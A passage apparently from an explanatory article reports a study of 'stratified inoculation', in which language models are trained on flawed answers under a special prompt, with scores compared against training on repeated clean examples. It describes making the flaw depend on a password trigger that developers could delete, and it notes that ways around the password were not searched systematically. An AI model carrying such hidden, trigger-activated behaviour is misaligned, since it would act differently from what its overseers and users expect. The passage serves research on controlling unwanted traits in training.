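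The model also still shows the flaw when a prompt asks for it. The French model scored 90.6 for capitals with the original inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this response by replacing up to half of the flawed answers under that prompt with clean ones. They also tried making the flaw depend on a password, which developers could then delete from users' messages. Wrong passwords triggered the flaw much less than the right one, but the researchers didn't search systematically for ways around the password.

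Developers who have clean examples could also discard the flawed ones and train on the clean set repeatedly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this with about 250 clean examples per setup, each repeated about 20 times. In four of the six setups, the wanted trait scored higher than with stratified inoculation or at most about three points lower, and the flaw was no more common. Stratified inoculation did clearly better on historical context (83.0 against 66.2) and technical terms (80.1 against 73.0). In the technical-terms setup, nearly half of the answers from the model trained only on clean examples were too garbled to score. The flawed examples were therefore most useful where 250 clean ones were too few to teach the wanted trait.
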